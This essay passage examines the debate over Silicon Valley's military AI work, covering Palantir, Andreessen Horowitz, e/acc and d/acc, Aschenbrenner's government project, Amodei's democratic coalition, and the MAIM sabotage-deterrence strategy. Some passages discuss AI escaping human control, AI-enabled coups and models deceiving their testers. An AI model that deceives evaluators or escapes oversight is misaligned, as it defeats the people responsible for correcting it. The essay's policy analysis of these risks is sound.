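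Karp and Zamiska disagree with the investors about the market. They credit the atomic bomb and the internet to large government projects, and they write that the market "often fails to deliver what is most needed at the right time". They argue that Silicon Valley went wrong by following consumers' money. Andreessen Horowitz wants the state to behave more like the market, whereas Karp and Zamiska want technology companies to feel more responsible to the state. Both positions lead to the same contracts, which may explain why the two sides seldom acknowledge the disagreement.

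### What engineers owe the country

Karp and Zamiska begin their case for a duty to serve with history. The federal government paid for much of the early work in computing. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division did much to found the industry, built equipment for spy satellites, and for a time after the Second World War every ballistic missile in the US Navy came from Santa Clara County. The American military protects today's engineers, they say, who bear none of the burden. They conclude that the "engineering elite" has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

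Horowitz had friends who joined the armed forces, and he found it "very weird" that anyone would call it a moral position to deny them the best and safest equipment. Palantir argues that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, "and the same goes for software", while citizens continue to debate whether the Marine should have been sent.

This is a direct answer to Google's employees, who had said they could not hand moral responsibility for their work to someone else. Palantir holds that voters and the officials they elect are responsible for a war, and that an engineer who withholds the tools punishes soldiers for a decision they did not make. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, made much the same argument against Anthropic in 2026.

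It is plausible that programmers owe their country a debt, but it isn't obvious why they should repay it by building weapons, as Karp and Zamiska's argument requires. People also repay what they owe through taxes, civilian research and jury service. Karp and Zamiska say that the obligation includes working out "what are our values, and for what do we stand". An engineer who concludes that a certain war or surveillance programme betrays those values, and declines to work on it, seems to be doing some of what they ask.

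The rifle comparison also leaves out some differences. A Marine decides when to fire a rifle, but software that ranks targets shapes that decision. An immigration agency at home can also use the same data tools as easily as a brigade abroad. Horowitz's argument is easiest to accept for protective equipment, and an engineer could build better armour or medical software for soldiers and still refuse to build an autonomous weapon.

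Palantir goes further than most of its allies by proposing that the United States consider giving up its all-volunteer force and fight its next war only "if everyone shares in the risk and the cost". Universal service would address the complaint that a contractor profits from dangers other people face, and might make politicians slower to start wars. Investors have shown much less support for it than for faster procurement.

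Andreessen thinks the objections hardly deserve this much attention. He grants that there are "serious and legitimate differences in philosophy", but calls most of the arguments against military and border work emotional and thin. As evidence, he tells of a technology company whose staff protested against a contract with the immigration agency ICE around 2017. The chief executive invited a border official from the Obama administration to explain the subject to all the staff, and three people came. The low turnout may mean that those employees had stopped listening to their management, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong. The Maven letter, whatever its faults, made arguments that readers can check.

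### Refusal and rivals

Palantir argues in the fifth of its 22 points that AI weapons will be built regardless and that the question is "who will build them". The company adds that adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates". Karp and Zamiska particularly fear that the engineers best able to build drone swarms and military robots are also the most reluctant to do so.

This argument combines two claims. The first, that China will build AI weapons whatever American engineers do, is very likely true. The second, that an American company's refusal therefore weakens the United States, is hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. A refusal helps China little if other suppliers soon take over the work, as they mostly did after Google left Maven.

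The statement also treats the spread of these weapons as settled and leaves open only "who will build them". Governments can also decide whether to build a weapon at all, and they have sometimes agreed to give up a whole class of weapons, with mixed results. Under the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the United States and many other countries stayed out of the field, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after signing. That history can support either side of the argument, and autonomous weapons are at least as hard to inspect as biological ones.

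Palantir's full sentence ends with the words "and for what purpose". Supporters of conditional supply could endorse that sentence, but they disagree with Palantir about whether the builder should have any say in the purpose.

### Effective accelerationists on defence

This programme is easily confused with effective accelerationism, and the two camps know each other well. Andreessen closed his manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the online accounts of the movement's founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. diyhpl.us (2023) hosts a transcript of an online discussion from that March, billed as bayeslord against Andreessen. In it, the man behind the Beff account recalls that the founders chose the movement's name partly to "troll" effective altruists.

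Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a start-up designing a new kind of AI chip. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours whatever is best at capturing energy and using it to grow. He treats capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds ways to do this faster than any regulator could. He opposes control from above, and the notes never mention armies, weapons or the Pentagon.

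When Verdon does talk about governments, he mostly sounds worried by them. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), the page for an interview that also covered an AI arms race with China, describes his company's aim as keeping artificial general intelligence out of the control of any single corporation or government. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls the concentration of AI in a few hands one of the biggest existential risks, especially if control falls to a mix of government and the companies that control the flow of information.

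Karp and Zamiska ask for "a union of the state and the software industry". Verdon's warning reads almost like an objection to this, although he has not aimed it at them, and he might well prefer a Pentagon with fifty small suppliers to one with five large ones. The movements also differ in their loyalties. The American Dynamism partners start from loyalty to the United States and its allies, while Verdon's notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning to human beings as the form intelligence must take.

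The main e/acc texts contain very little about defence and nothing that amounts to a defence policy. The investors have taken an attitude and some vocabulary from the movement. People who blame military AI on "accelerationists" are usually thinking of Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir and Anduril.

### Buterin's dissent

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay in November 2023. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that most delay is harmful, but disagreed that all technology should be advanced equally. He proposed an approach called d/acc, in which the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". It would put protective inventions first, such as vaccines, secure software and fact-checking tools.

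Buterin's reasons are partly political. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* summarises an interview in which he says that islands trading by sea have tended towards freedom and openness, while the open steppe, where anyone could ride in and kill you, produced a politics of conquest. He argues that technology can shape politics too, because a world in which attack is easy pushes people towards harsh rulers who promise safety.

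He also told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on pressing global problems, why AI might upset the balance between countries and companies. A 10% lead stays at 10% if everyone's AI improves at the same steady rate, but even a small lead grows if progress speeds itself up. In the worst case, someone discovers one great improvement, uses it to find all the others first, and gets so far ahead that no one can challenge them.

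Andreessen Horowitz's partners would take this as a reason for America to hurry, while Buterin sees it as a reason to fear any winner, including his own side. In January 2025 he went further and suggested that governments build the means to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that delaying AI is a form of murder.

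Applied to the Pentagon, d/acc would favour missile defence, drone interceptors and the repair of insecure software over long-range attack drones and mass surveillance. The scheme's weakness is that weapons can serve both defence and attack. An interceptor drone needs only new software and a small charge to become an attack drone, and a country with good defences can attack its neighbours more safely. Long-range strikes can also serve defence, and Ukraine has defended itself in large part by hitting airfields and refineries deep inside Russia. Even where Buterin's distinction can't classify a weapon as defensive or offensive, it can still be used to ask whether a purchase helps the weaker side hold out.

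a16z has given Buterin a platform despite his dissent. He debated Verdon in March 2026 on a show run by the firm's cryptocurrency arm, as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) records, and the firm republished the episode as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The advertised topics included surveillance and the concentration of power, but not defence procurement.

### Money, contracts and appointments

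Andreessen Horowitz raised $600 million for its first American Dynamism fund in 2024 and just under $1.2 billion for the second, which it announced in January 2026. The second was about 8 per cent of the more than $15 billion the firm raised in that round. Neither figure is an exact measure of the firm's stake in military technology, because the funds also invest in manufacturing, energy and public safety, and some of the firm's defence holdings are in its other funds.

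The contracts are larger, but their headline values are ceilings, not promises to spend. In the summer of 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which merged 75 existing contracts into one. Palantir's revenue from the whole United States government, including civilian agencies, was about $1.2 billion in 2024. The Pentagon also raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. Anduril, one of Andreessen Horowitz's best-known defence investments, took over an Army headset programme from Microsoft that had a ceiling of about $22 billion when it began. OpenAI won an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each won one with the same ceiling in July. For comparison, Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional contractor, receives tens of billions of dollars from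 the Pentagon every year.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million in 2024 to Right for America, a political group that backed Donald Trump, though Horowitz later said he would also give to Kamala Harris's campaign. They said they supported Trump mainly for his policies on start-up taxes, cryptocurrency and AI regulation, and their firm has since spent much larger sums on AI regulation. The donations are therefore weak evidence of their views on defence. Palantir spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly half of what Lockheed Martin spent.

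Appointments probably matter more than donations. In May 2025 the Senate confirmed Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and technology investor, as under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He soon gained authority over the Pentagon's main AI office. Directive 3000.09 also makes the holder of his post one of three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can start. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary, co-founded the private equity firm Cerberus. Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the second-highest civilian post in the Army. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and the firm has in turn taken on Bryan Fenton, a retired general who commanded American special operations forces.

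In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its new Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. The Army said it wanted their advice on adopting technology and would keep them away from decisions that could benefit their companies. Palantir's $10 billion agreement with the Army came less than two months later. No public evidence connects the agreement to the appointments, and an agreement that combines 75 contracts takes longer than that to negotiate. But suspicions of a connection are hard to dispel when Palantir's chief technology officer, Sankar, is also an Army officer.

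### The procurement reforms of 2025

In September 2025, Ulevitch and colleagues asked the Pentagon to make five changes: look for commercial products first, manage related programmes together as portfolios, stop favouring companies because they had held contracts before, count more firms as "non-traditional" contractors with lighter paperwork, and give procurement staff better reasons to take risks. The government acted in at least four of these areas that year.

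| What the investors asked for | What the government did in 2025 | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products first | In April Trump ordered the Pentagon to give them first preference | Congress wrote a preference for them into law in 1994 |
| Portfolios in place of single programmes | In November Hegseth put "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of groups of programmes | An expert panel created by Congress recommended it in 2019 |
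| Lighter rules for non-traditional contractors | The defence bill signed in December freed them from several accounting and pricing rules | Senator Roger Wicker proposed similar relief in December 2024 |
| New incentives for procurement staff | Trump's April order told the Pentagon to judge staff partly on whether they consider commercial products first | Congress set training and career rules for these staff in 1990 |

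The match is close, but the dates weigh against cause and effect. By the time the firm published its essay, Trump's order was five months old and the main House and Senate reform bills were public. Reform already had support in both parties. Ulevitch and colleagues themselves quoted Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who wanted to blow up the system "instead of tweaking it".

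The investors' efforts, however, began before the essay. Boyle had been making the same complaint publicly since 2021. Palantir sued in 2016 to make the Army obey the 1994 law on commercial products, and it won, which changed what every later start-up could demand. It is fair to conclude that these companies and investors helped build an agreement that many others shared, and that some of the people now responsible for carrying it out are sympathetic to them. Showing that they caused a particular clause would require evidence that they supplied its wording or that it changed after they lobbied.

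They also did not get everything they wanted. Congress still funds thousands of separate budget lines, so a portfolio executive who finds a better drone cannot simply move money to it from a worse one.

### Incentives, conflicts of interest and testing

When Andreessen published his manifesto, the reporter Ben Collins pointed out that Andreessen's firm had recently moved into military technology, according to VentureBeat. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments are sound. A more substantial worry is that venture capital depends on rapid growth. Most investments in a fund fail or barely pay, so the fund needs a few companies to become enormous, usually within about ten years. In defence, that means winning large contracts quickly from a single customer. The political theorist Elke Schwarz has argued that this brings a start-up culture of speed and bold promises into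 decisions about killing, where caution is more valuable.

In the firm's own essay, Ulevitch and colleagues write that China "is preparing to invade Taiwan as early as 2027". William Burns, then director of the CIA, was more careful in 2023. He said that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade then or at any other time. The essay's wording helps the case for buying quickly and may reflect the firm's financial interest, but it doesn't prove a financial motive, since many generals with no shares in Anduril blur the same distinction.

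The investors have a reasonable reply on incentives. Traditional contractors often develop weapons at the government's expense and earn a fee on top of their costs, so they can profit from delay. Anduril and its competitors build prototypes with private money and lose it if nobody buys. That is a better deal for taxpayers during development. The advantage shrinks once a whole command relies on a company's software, because replacing it becomes slow and expensive, and the start-up then has the same entrenched position its founders used to complain about. Horowitz said openly that selling to allies "makes the economics for these companies work better", and a firm with that interest will not be the best judge of which allies should have which weapons.

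Defenders respond to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that the Pentagon has always recruited from its suppliers and needs people who understand modern software. Both points are true, and the Pentagon recruited from Raytheon and Boeing before it turned to technology executives. But the conflicts remain, and the usual remedies are to sell the shares and stay out of decisions that affect them. Obadal at first planned to keep stock in Anduril while helping to run the Army, and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged him to sell. A reviewer at Econlib raised a broader concern, asking what role a partnership between engineers and political leaders "would leave for the rest of us".

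The programme is most vulnerable to criticism over testing. Andreessen Horowitz's partners admire how Ukrainian units try something, see it fail and have a new version within days. In an internal memo in September 2025, the Army's technology staff rated an early version of a battlefield network built by Anduril, Palantir and others as "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw which data or check that the software was secure. The Army and the companies said they had fixed the problems within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software failed at sea during a Navy exercise earlier that year. Anduril replied that tests are meant to expose such failures.

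That is a good answer as long as someone independent is watching the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 to 46, calling much of its work redundant. The office tells Congress and the services whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. The companies' fast method gives it more to check, because each new version of the software can behave differently from the last. When a cheap surveillance drone crashes in the desert, its makers lose little and can learn from the failure. When software that picks targets fails, it may cause a strike on the wrong building, and the failure may go unreported because the people who could report it were killed.

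## The case among AI safety advocates for working with the military

Defence investors mostly worry that AI will reach American forces too slowly. AI safety advocates worry that people will lose control of it, or that it will let a few people rule everyone else. Some of these advocates nevertheless came to advise AI companies to work with the Pentagon, much as the investors do.

Few people would have predicted that AI safety advocates would argue for working with the military in 2018, when DeepMind's three founders signed a Future of Life Institute pledge never to take part in building lethal autonomous weapons. Views changed mostly because of new forecasts. By 2024 many safety researchers expected AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years, and some expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, soon afterwards. The advocates of military work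 believed governments would then compete for it whether or not careful companies took part. They concluded that a democracy had better get there first, with enough of a lead to be careful. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, says the safety community has increasingly split into two camps, his own and one that wants to "race to superintelligence safely".

### Aschenbrenner's government project

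Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027 (Kannegieter, 2024).

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do AI research would improve itself very quickly, causing an "intelligence explosion". The country that owned it would have billions of automated scientists and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in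 superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China would give the United States time for safety work. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control, which would be too risky with a lead of only two months. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it and win within months. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept limits on its AI. He also writes that American labs "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military".

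In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress finds trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government's relationship with the labs might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing, so the companies could stay private. He supports state control mainly because only the government can protect the work from Chinese spies, and because no chief executive should command what amounts to the most powerful weapon in the world. He calls his main claim descriptive, though he also writes that a government project is the only sane option.

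The Gulf War comparison is weaker than it looks because the coalition's advantage lay in thousands of finished weapons and in crews who had trained on them for years. A lab that designs a better missile still needs someone to build it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories too, which adds another uncertain forecast to the argument.

His case for government control also has a gap. He trusts the existing chain of command partly because generals refuse illegal orders, but he warns elsewhere that a dictator with a robot army would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt, because robots obey. The same would be true of an American president with a robot army. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, discusses this danger and includes plans for making a centralised project "coup-proof". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,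 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project under direct government control.

Aschenbrenner's ideas spread quickly. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of AGI to the step from atomic to thermonuclear weapons. Government policy has not followed, though. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by 21 May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it checked had come true or were on course, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the forecasts have deadlines in 2028 or later.

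Aschenbrenner also stands to profit if his forecasts are right. According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants democracies to lead, but he would give private companies a larger role. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, since it can help either side in a conflict.

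Amodei therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would stay permanently stronger.

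Amodei added limits in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By then Anthropic had supplied the military for more than a year. He still wanted to arm democracies, but "carefully and within limits". He compared democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argued that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

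He applied the rule to four tools. He called mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He considered fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases because democracies may need them for defense. His main fear about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could run an army of drones, whereas armies have always depended on many people agreeing to follow orders. He suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons.

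Amodei also explained why existing law may not be enough. He wrote that the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. This is one of the better arguments against "any lawful use", since the law allows this harm only because it used to be impractical.

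Amodei's rule is hard to apply. Autocracies and democracies both buy missile defences and spy satellites, so whether a use is autocratic depends mainly on whom it targets and who can stop it. Amodei did not say who should decide when a government and its supplier disagree. Anthropic faced such a disagreement a month later, when it refused to drop its bans on two uses.

Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accused Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" and of giving a terrible power to a military under President Trump's command. The first charge is partly unfair, because Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party. The second is harder to answer, because his case for supplying the military relies on democratic safeguards that he says are eroding in some countries, and he doesn't say how far they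 must erode before a supplier should stop.

### Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the center organised a one-sentence statement, signed by Amodei and many others, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was running Scale AI, a data company that won a Pentagon contract for AI-assisted military planning that March.

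They reject a national AGI project like Aschenbrenner's because they think rivals would not sit and watch. A huge computing site in the desert is easy to see and to attack. They argue that the great powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which works roughly like this:

1. A state learns, from spies or satellites, that a rival is close to building AI that would let it dominate everyone else.
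2. The state cannot safely wait. If the rival keeps control of the AI, the state is at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone may die.
3. The state therefore sabotages the project. It can begin secretly, by corrupting a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.
4. Each government knows that the others would do this, so none makes the attempt.

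To make this more stable, the three propose that governments clarify their escalation ladders, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections that show what a site is doing.

Besides deterrence, the strategy calls for nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, labs would guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, the United States would make more of its own AI chips, secure its supply of drones and drone parts, and bring AI into its armed forces. The strategy combines restraint about superintelligence with fast adoption of ordinary military AI.

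MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state can wait until missiles are in the air and still retaliate from its submarines. Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival succeeds, and it may not know when that is. Nobody agrees on which training run would be too dangerous to allow, and a crucial advance might be an idea in a researcher's notebook. Sabotage usually delays a project by months, so a determined rival could rebuild. Defenders of MAIM could reply that states will think about sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it, and that clear rules are safer than improvising. That seems right, but it supports talks between Washington and Beijing more than confidence in the threat of sabotage.

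### The race as a two-country game

Much of this disagreement depends on a few numbers. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race to superintelligence or to hold back. The country that arrives first gains 20 points, and the one that arrives second loses 20. If both hold back, they develop AI slowly and safely, and each gains 10. In an accident, people lose control of the AI and both countries lose 100. The chance of an accident is 5% if one country races and 20% if both do, because a close race leaves no time for checks. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, describes this as an "extreme pressure to cut corners".

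A country that races alone can expect a payoff of 14 (95% of 20 minus 5% of 100), while the country that held back can expect −24. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, and the accident risk leaves each with an expected payoff of −20.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States −24, China 14 |
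| **United States races** | United States 14, China −24 | −20 each |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing gives the United States a payoff of 14 instead of 10, and if China races, −20 instead of −24. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −20, when each could have had 10 if both had held back. Aschenbrenner and Amodei believe the world is in this situation.

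But the result depends on the numbers. If arriving second loses a country only 10 points, it gets −14.5 by holding back against a rival that races and −16 by racing too, so it should hold back. If the accident risks double, to 10% and 40%, holding back is better whatever the other country does, even with the original 20 points at stake. But racing is better again, even at the doubled risks, if the stakes rise to 60 points for first place and −60 for second, as they might for someone who expects the loser to live under a permanent dictatorship.

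An agreement's stability also depends on how likely inspectors are to catch cheating. At the original numbers, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gains 14 instead of 10. If inspectors detect the violation early enough for the other side to catch up, both countries end up with −20. Cheating is then worse than complying, on average, once the chance of detection passes about 12%. With 60 points at stake, that threshold rises to about 58%. Aschenbrenner's claim that a treaty would be unstable therefore depends on his belief that a lead of a few months would decide everything.

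A country with a long enough lead can go slowly, avoid the accident and still arrive first. That outcome is worth 20 to the leader, and it is what Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want. But the country behind then expects −20, no better than it gets from an all-out race, so it has little to lose by attacking the leader's data centres. The plan also works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and a government that has just won a race may prefer to stay ahead.

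The game is about building AI, which is different from supplying the Pentagon. Software that summarises intelligence reports does little to bring superintelligence closer. To justify military contracts by appealing to the race, Amodei must also claim that a democracy gains no security from its companies' AI unless its armed forces can use it. That claim is reasonable for defending Taiwan's networks or shooting down drones, but it doesn't show that every military use is urgent.

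### The Palantir partnership

On 7 November 2024, a month after *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud servers, for work classified up to "secret". The companies said Claude would help officials search large amounts of data, spot patterns and review documents faster.

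In June 2024, Anthropic prepared for its partnership with Palantir by letting selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. These conditions made Palantir an odd partner, since its leaders think elected governments should decide how to use the tools they buy. Amodei later explained the reason for supplying the government in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that democracies must be able to match and outclass autocracies militarily.

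Critics quoted by The Decoder pointed out that Palantir also helps the immigration agency ICE track migrants. That is close to the danger Amodei himself describes, of a government using AI against people inside its own borders. The criticism does not show that Claude was used to track migrants. But a company that supplies its model through another company's platform may find it harder to see how the customer uses it, and conditions on use have little effect if nobody can detect violations.

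### Export controls

Safety advocates and China hawks agree most readily on stopping China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Hawks want to weaken China's armed forces, while Amodei wants a buffer of a few years that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He calls export controls perhaps the most important single action. He considers stopping AI altogether "untenable" because autocracies would carry on, though he has since proposed laws to pace its development.

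Anthropic backed this position with more than $1 million in lobbying over export controls in a single quarter of 2025, according to Akim's *Same Stance, Different Dance*. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the Trump administration's decision to allow some chip sales to China "crazy" and likened it to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's language about China and believed that most of his Anthropic colleagues also disagreed with it.

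Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so the controls help its business, though many supporters of the controls don't sell AI. A bigger problem is that safety advocates and hawks want a lead over China for different purposes. A hawk who has gained a two-year lead has no obvious reason to give up six months of it for safety tests. The alliance has also been losing. Dubach found that the controls had loosened by May 2026.

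### Campaigners for a pause or a treaty

Other safety advocates think the strategy is a mistake. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is "fundamentally flawed" and against the interests of the United States. He reasons that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so an accident is so likely that a country would gain little or nothing by building it first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about uncontrolled AI for more than two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues there have drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans some research. People could keep using today's safe systems. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust each other, so verification is central to the plan.

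Verification is more promising for limits on training AI models than for limits on autonomous weapons. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can count chips and spot power lines. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so any limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

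Amodei answers that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce such a deal, and that the economic and military benefits are too great for China to give up. He sees some chance of international restraint on biological weapons, though, because dictators also fear terrorists releasing a plague. But if superintelligence is as likely to escape control as Tegmark thinks, dictators have the same reason to fear it. The two camps therefore disagree partly about what Chinese leaders believe, which neither can know well. They also need some of the same tools, since a treaty and export controls would both depend on knowing where the chips are.

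### Safety language and defence standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, make a different criticism. They think AI safety advocates have made military systems less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to measure the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should calculate risks and the public, through its representatives, should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

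Safety engineers still start with a limit that society has accepted, then build a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular setting. Under one common scale, a system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and a system at the loosest level at most once in ten.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", keeping safety terms but changing what they mean. They say Google DeepMind treats a safety case as a way to set targets, when its purpose is to prove that a system meets them. Other developers promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but attach no number to the promise. "Red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, cannot show that a model is reliable at identifying a target. Aviation regulators certify particular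 aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, but the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI until late 2024, tested models for general capabilities. Talk of an arms race with China then makes the weaker standard seem patriotic.

Their point about testing is convincing, because a high score on a general examination is a poor predictor of how often a model will mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. It is less clear that safety advocates caused the standards to fall. Pentagon officials and defence investors had their own reasons for wanting speed, and Hegseth halved the staff of the operational testing office. Anthropic has also made a traditional safety argument to the Pentagon. According to Akim, Amodei told officials that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help improve them.

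Safety researchers could also reply that Starr's methods require knowing the kind of failure to test for and roughly how often it happens. Nobody knows how often an AI will deceive its testers or help a terrorist make a virus. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many such dangers as speculative, but Anthropic's own measurements in 2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas relevant to biological weapons. The two kinds of testing measure different things, and a military system that uses a general model needs both.

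### Abiri on deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the politicians and companies that use the race as a reason to regulate less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions:

- **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
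- **Rules slow companies down.** He answers that good rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage invention, as environmental standards did for electric cars.
- **Going faster makes a country safer.** He thinks it brings more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and in the end AI that nobody can control.

If every country reasons this way, each gives up its own protection and none gains a lasting advantage.

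The first of his replies also weakens the safety advocates' case, because Amodei's buffer is worth little if it vanishes within a year. Aschenbrenner would say that American leads disappear because labs guard their secrets badly, and that even a few months could be decisive once AI is improving itself. A gap in test scores is also an unreliable measure of how many months ahead one side is, because two systems can be 2% apart on a test that both have nearly mastered and much further apart on harder work.

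Abiri's other two replies mostly don't apply to Amodei, who wants rules as well as a lead. Amodei supports laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, and he complained in January 2026 that Washington policymakers had largely rejected both regulation and chip controls. Abiri could answer that warnings about China help opponents of regulation regardless of the speaker's intent. Vice President Vance spoke of authoritarian regimes stealing AI in the same 2025 speech where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

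### Think tanks, fellowships and funders

Safety advocates also built lasting connections with government. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and national security. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and in 2022 became head of RAND, the research organisation that grew out of Air Force planning in the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and Politico reported that RAND staff helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI that year. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work in federal agencies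 and congressional offices.

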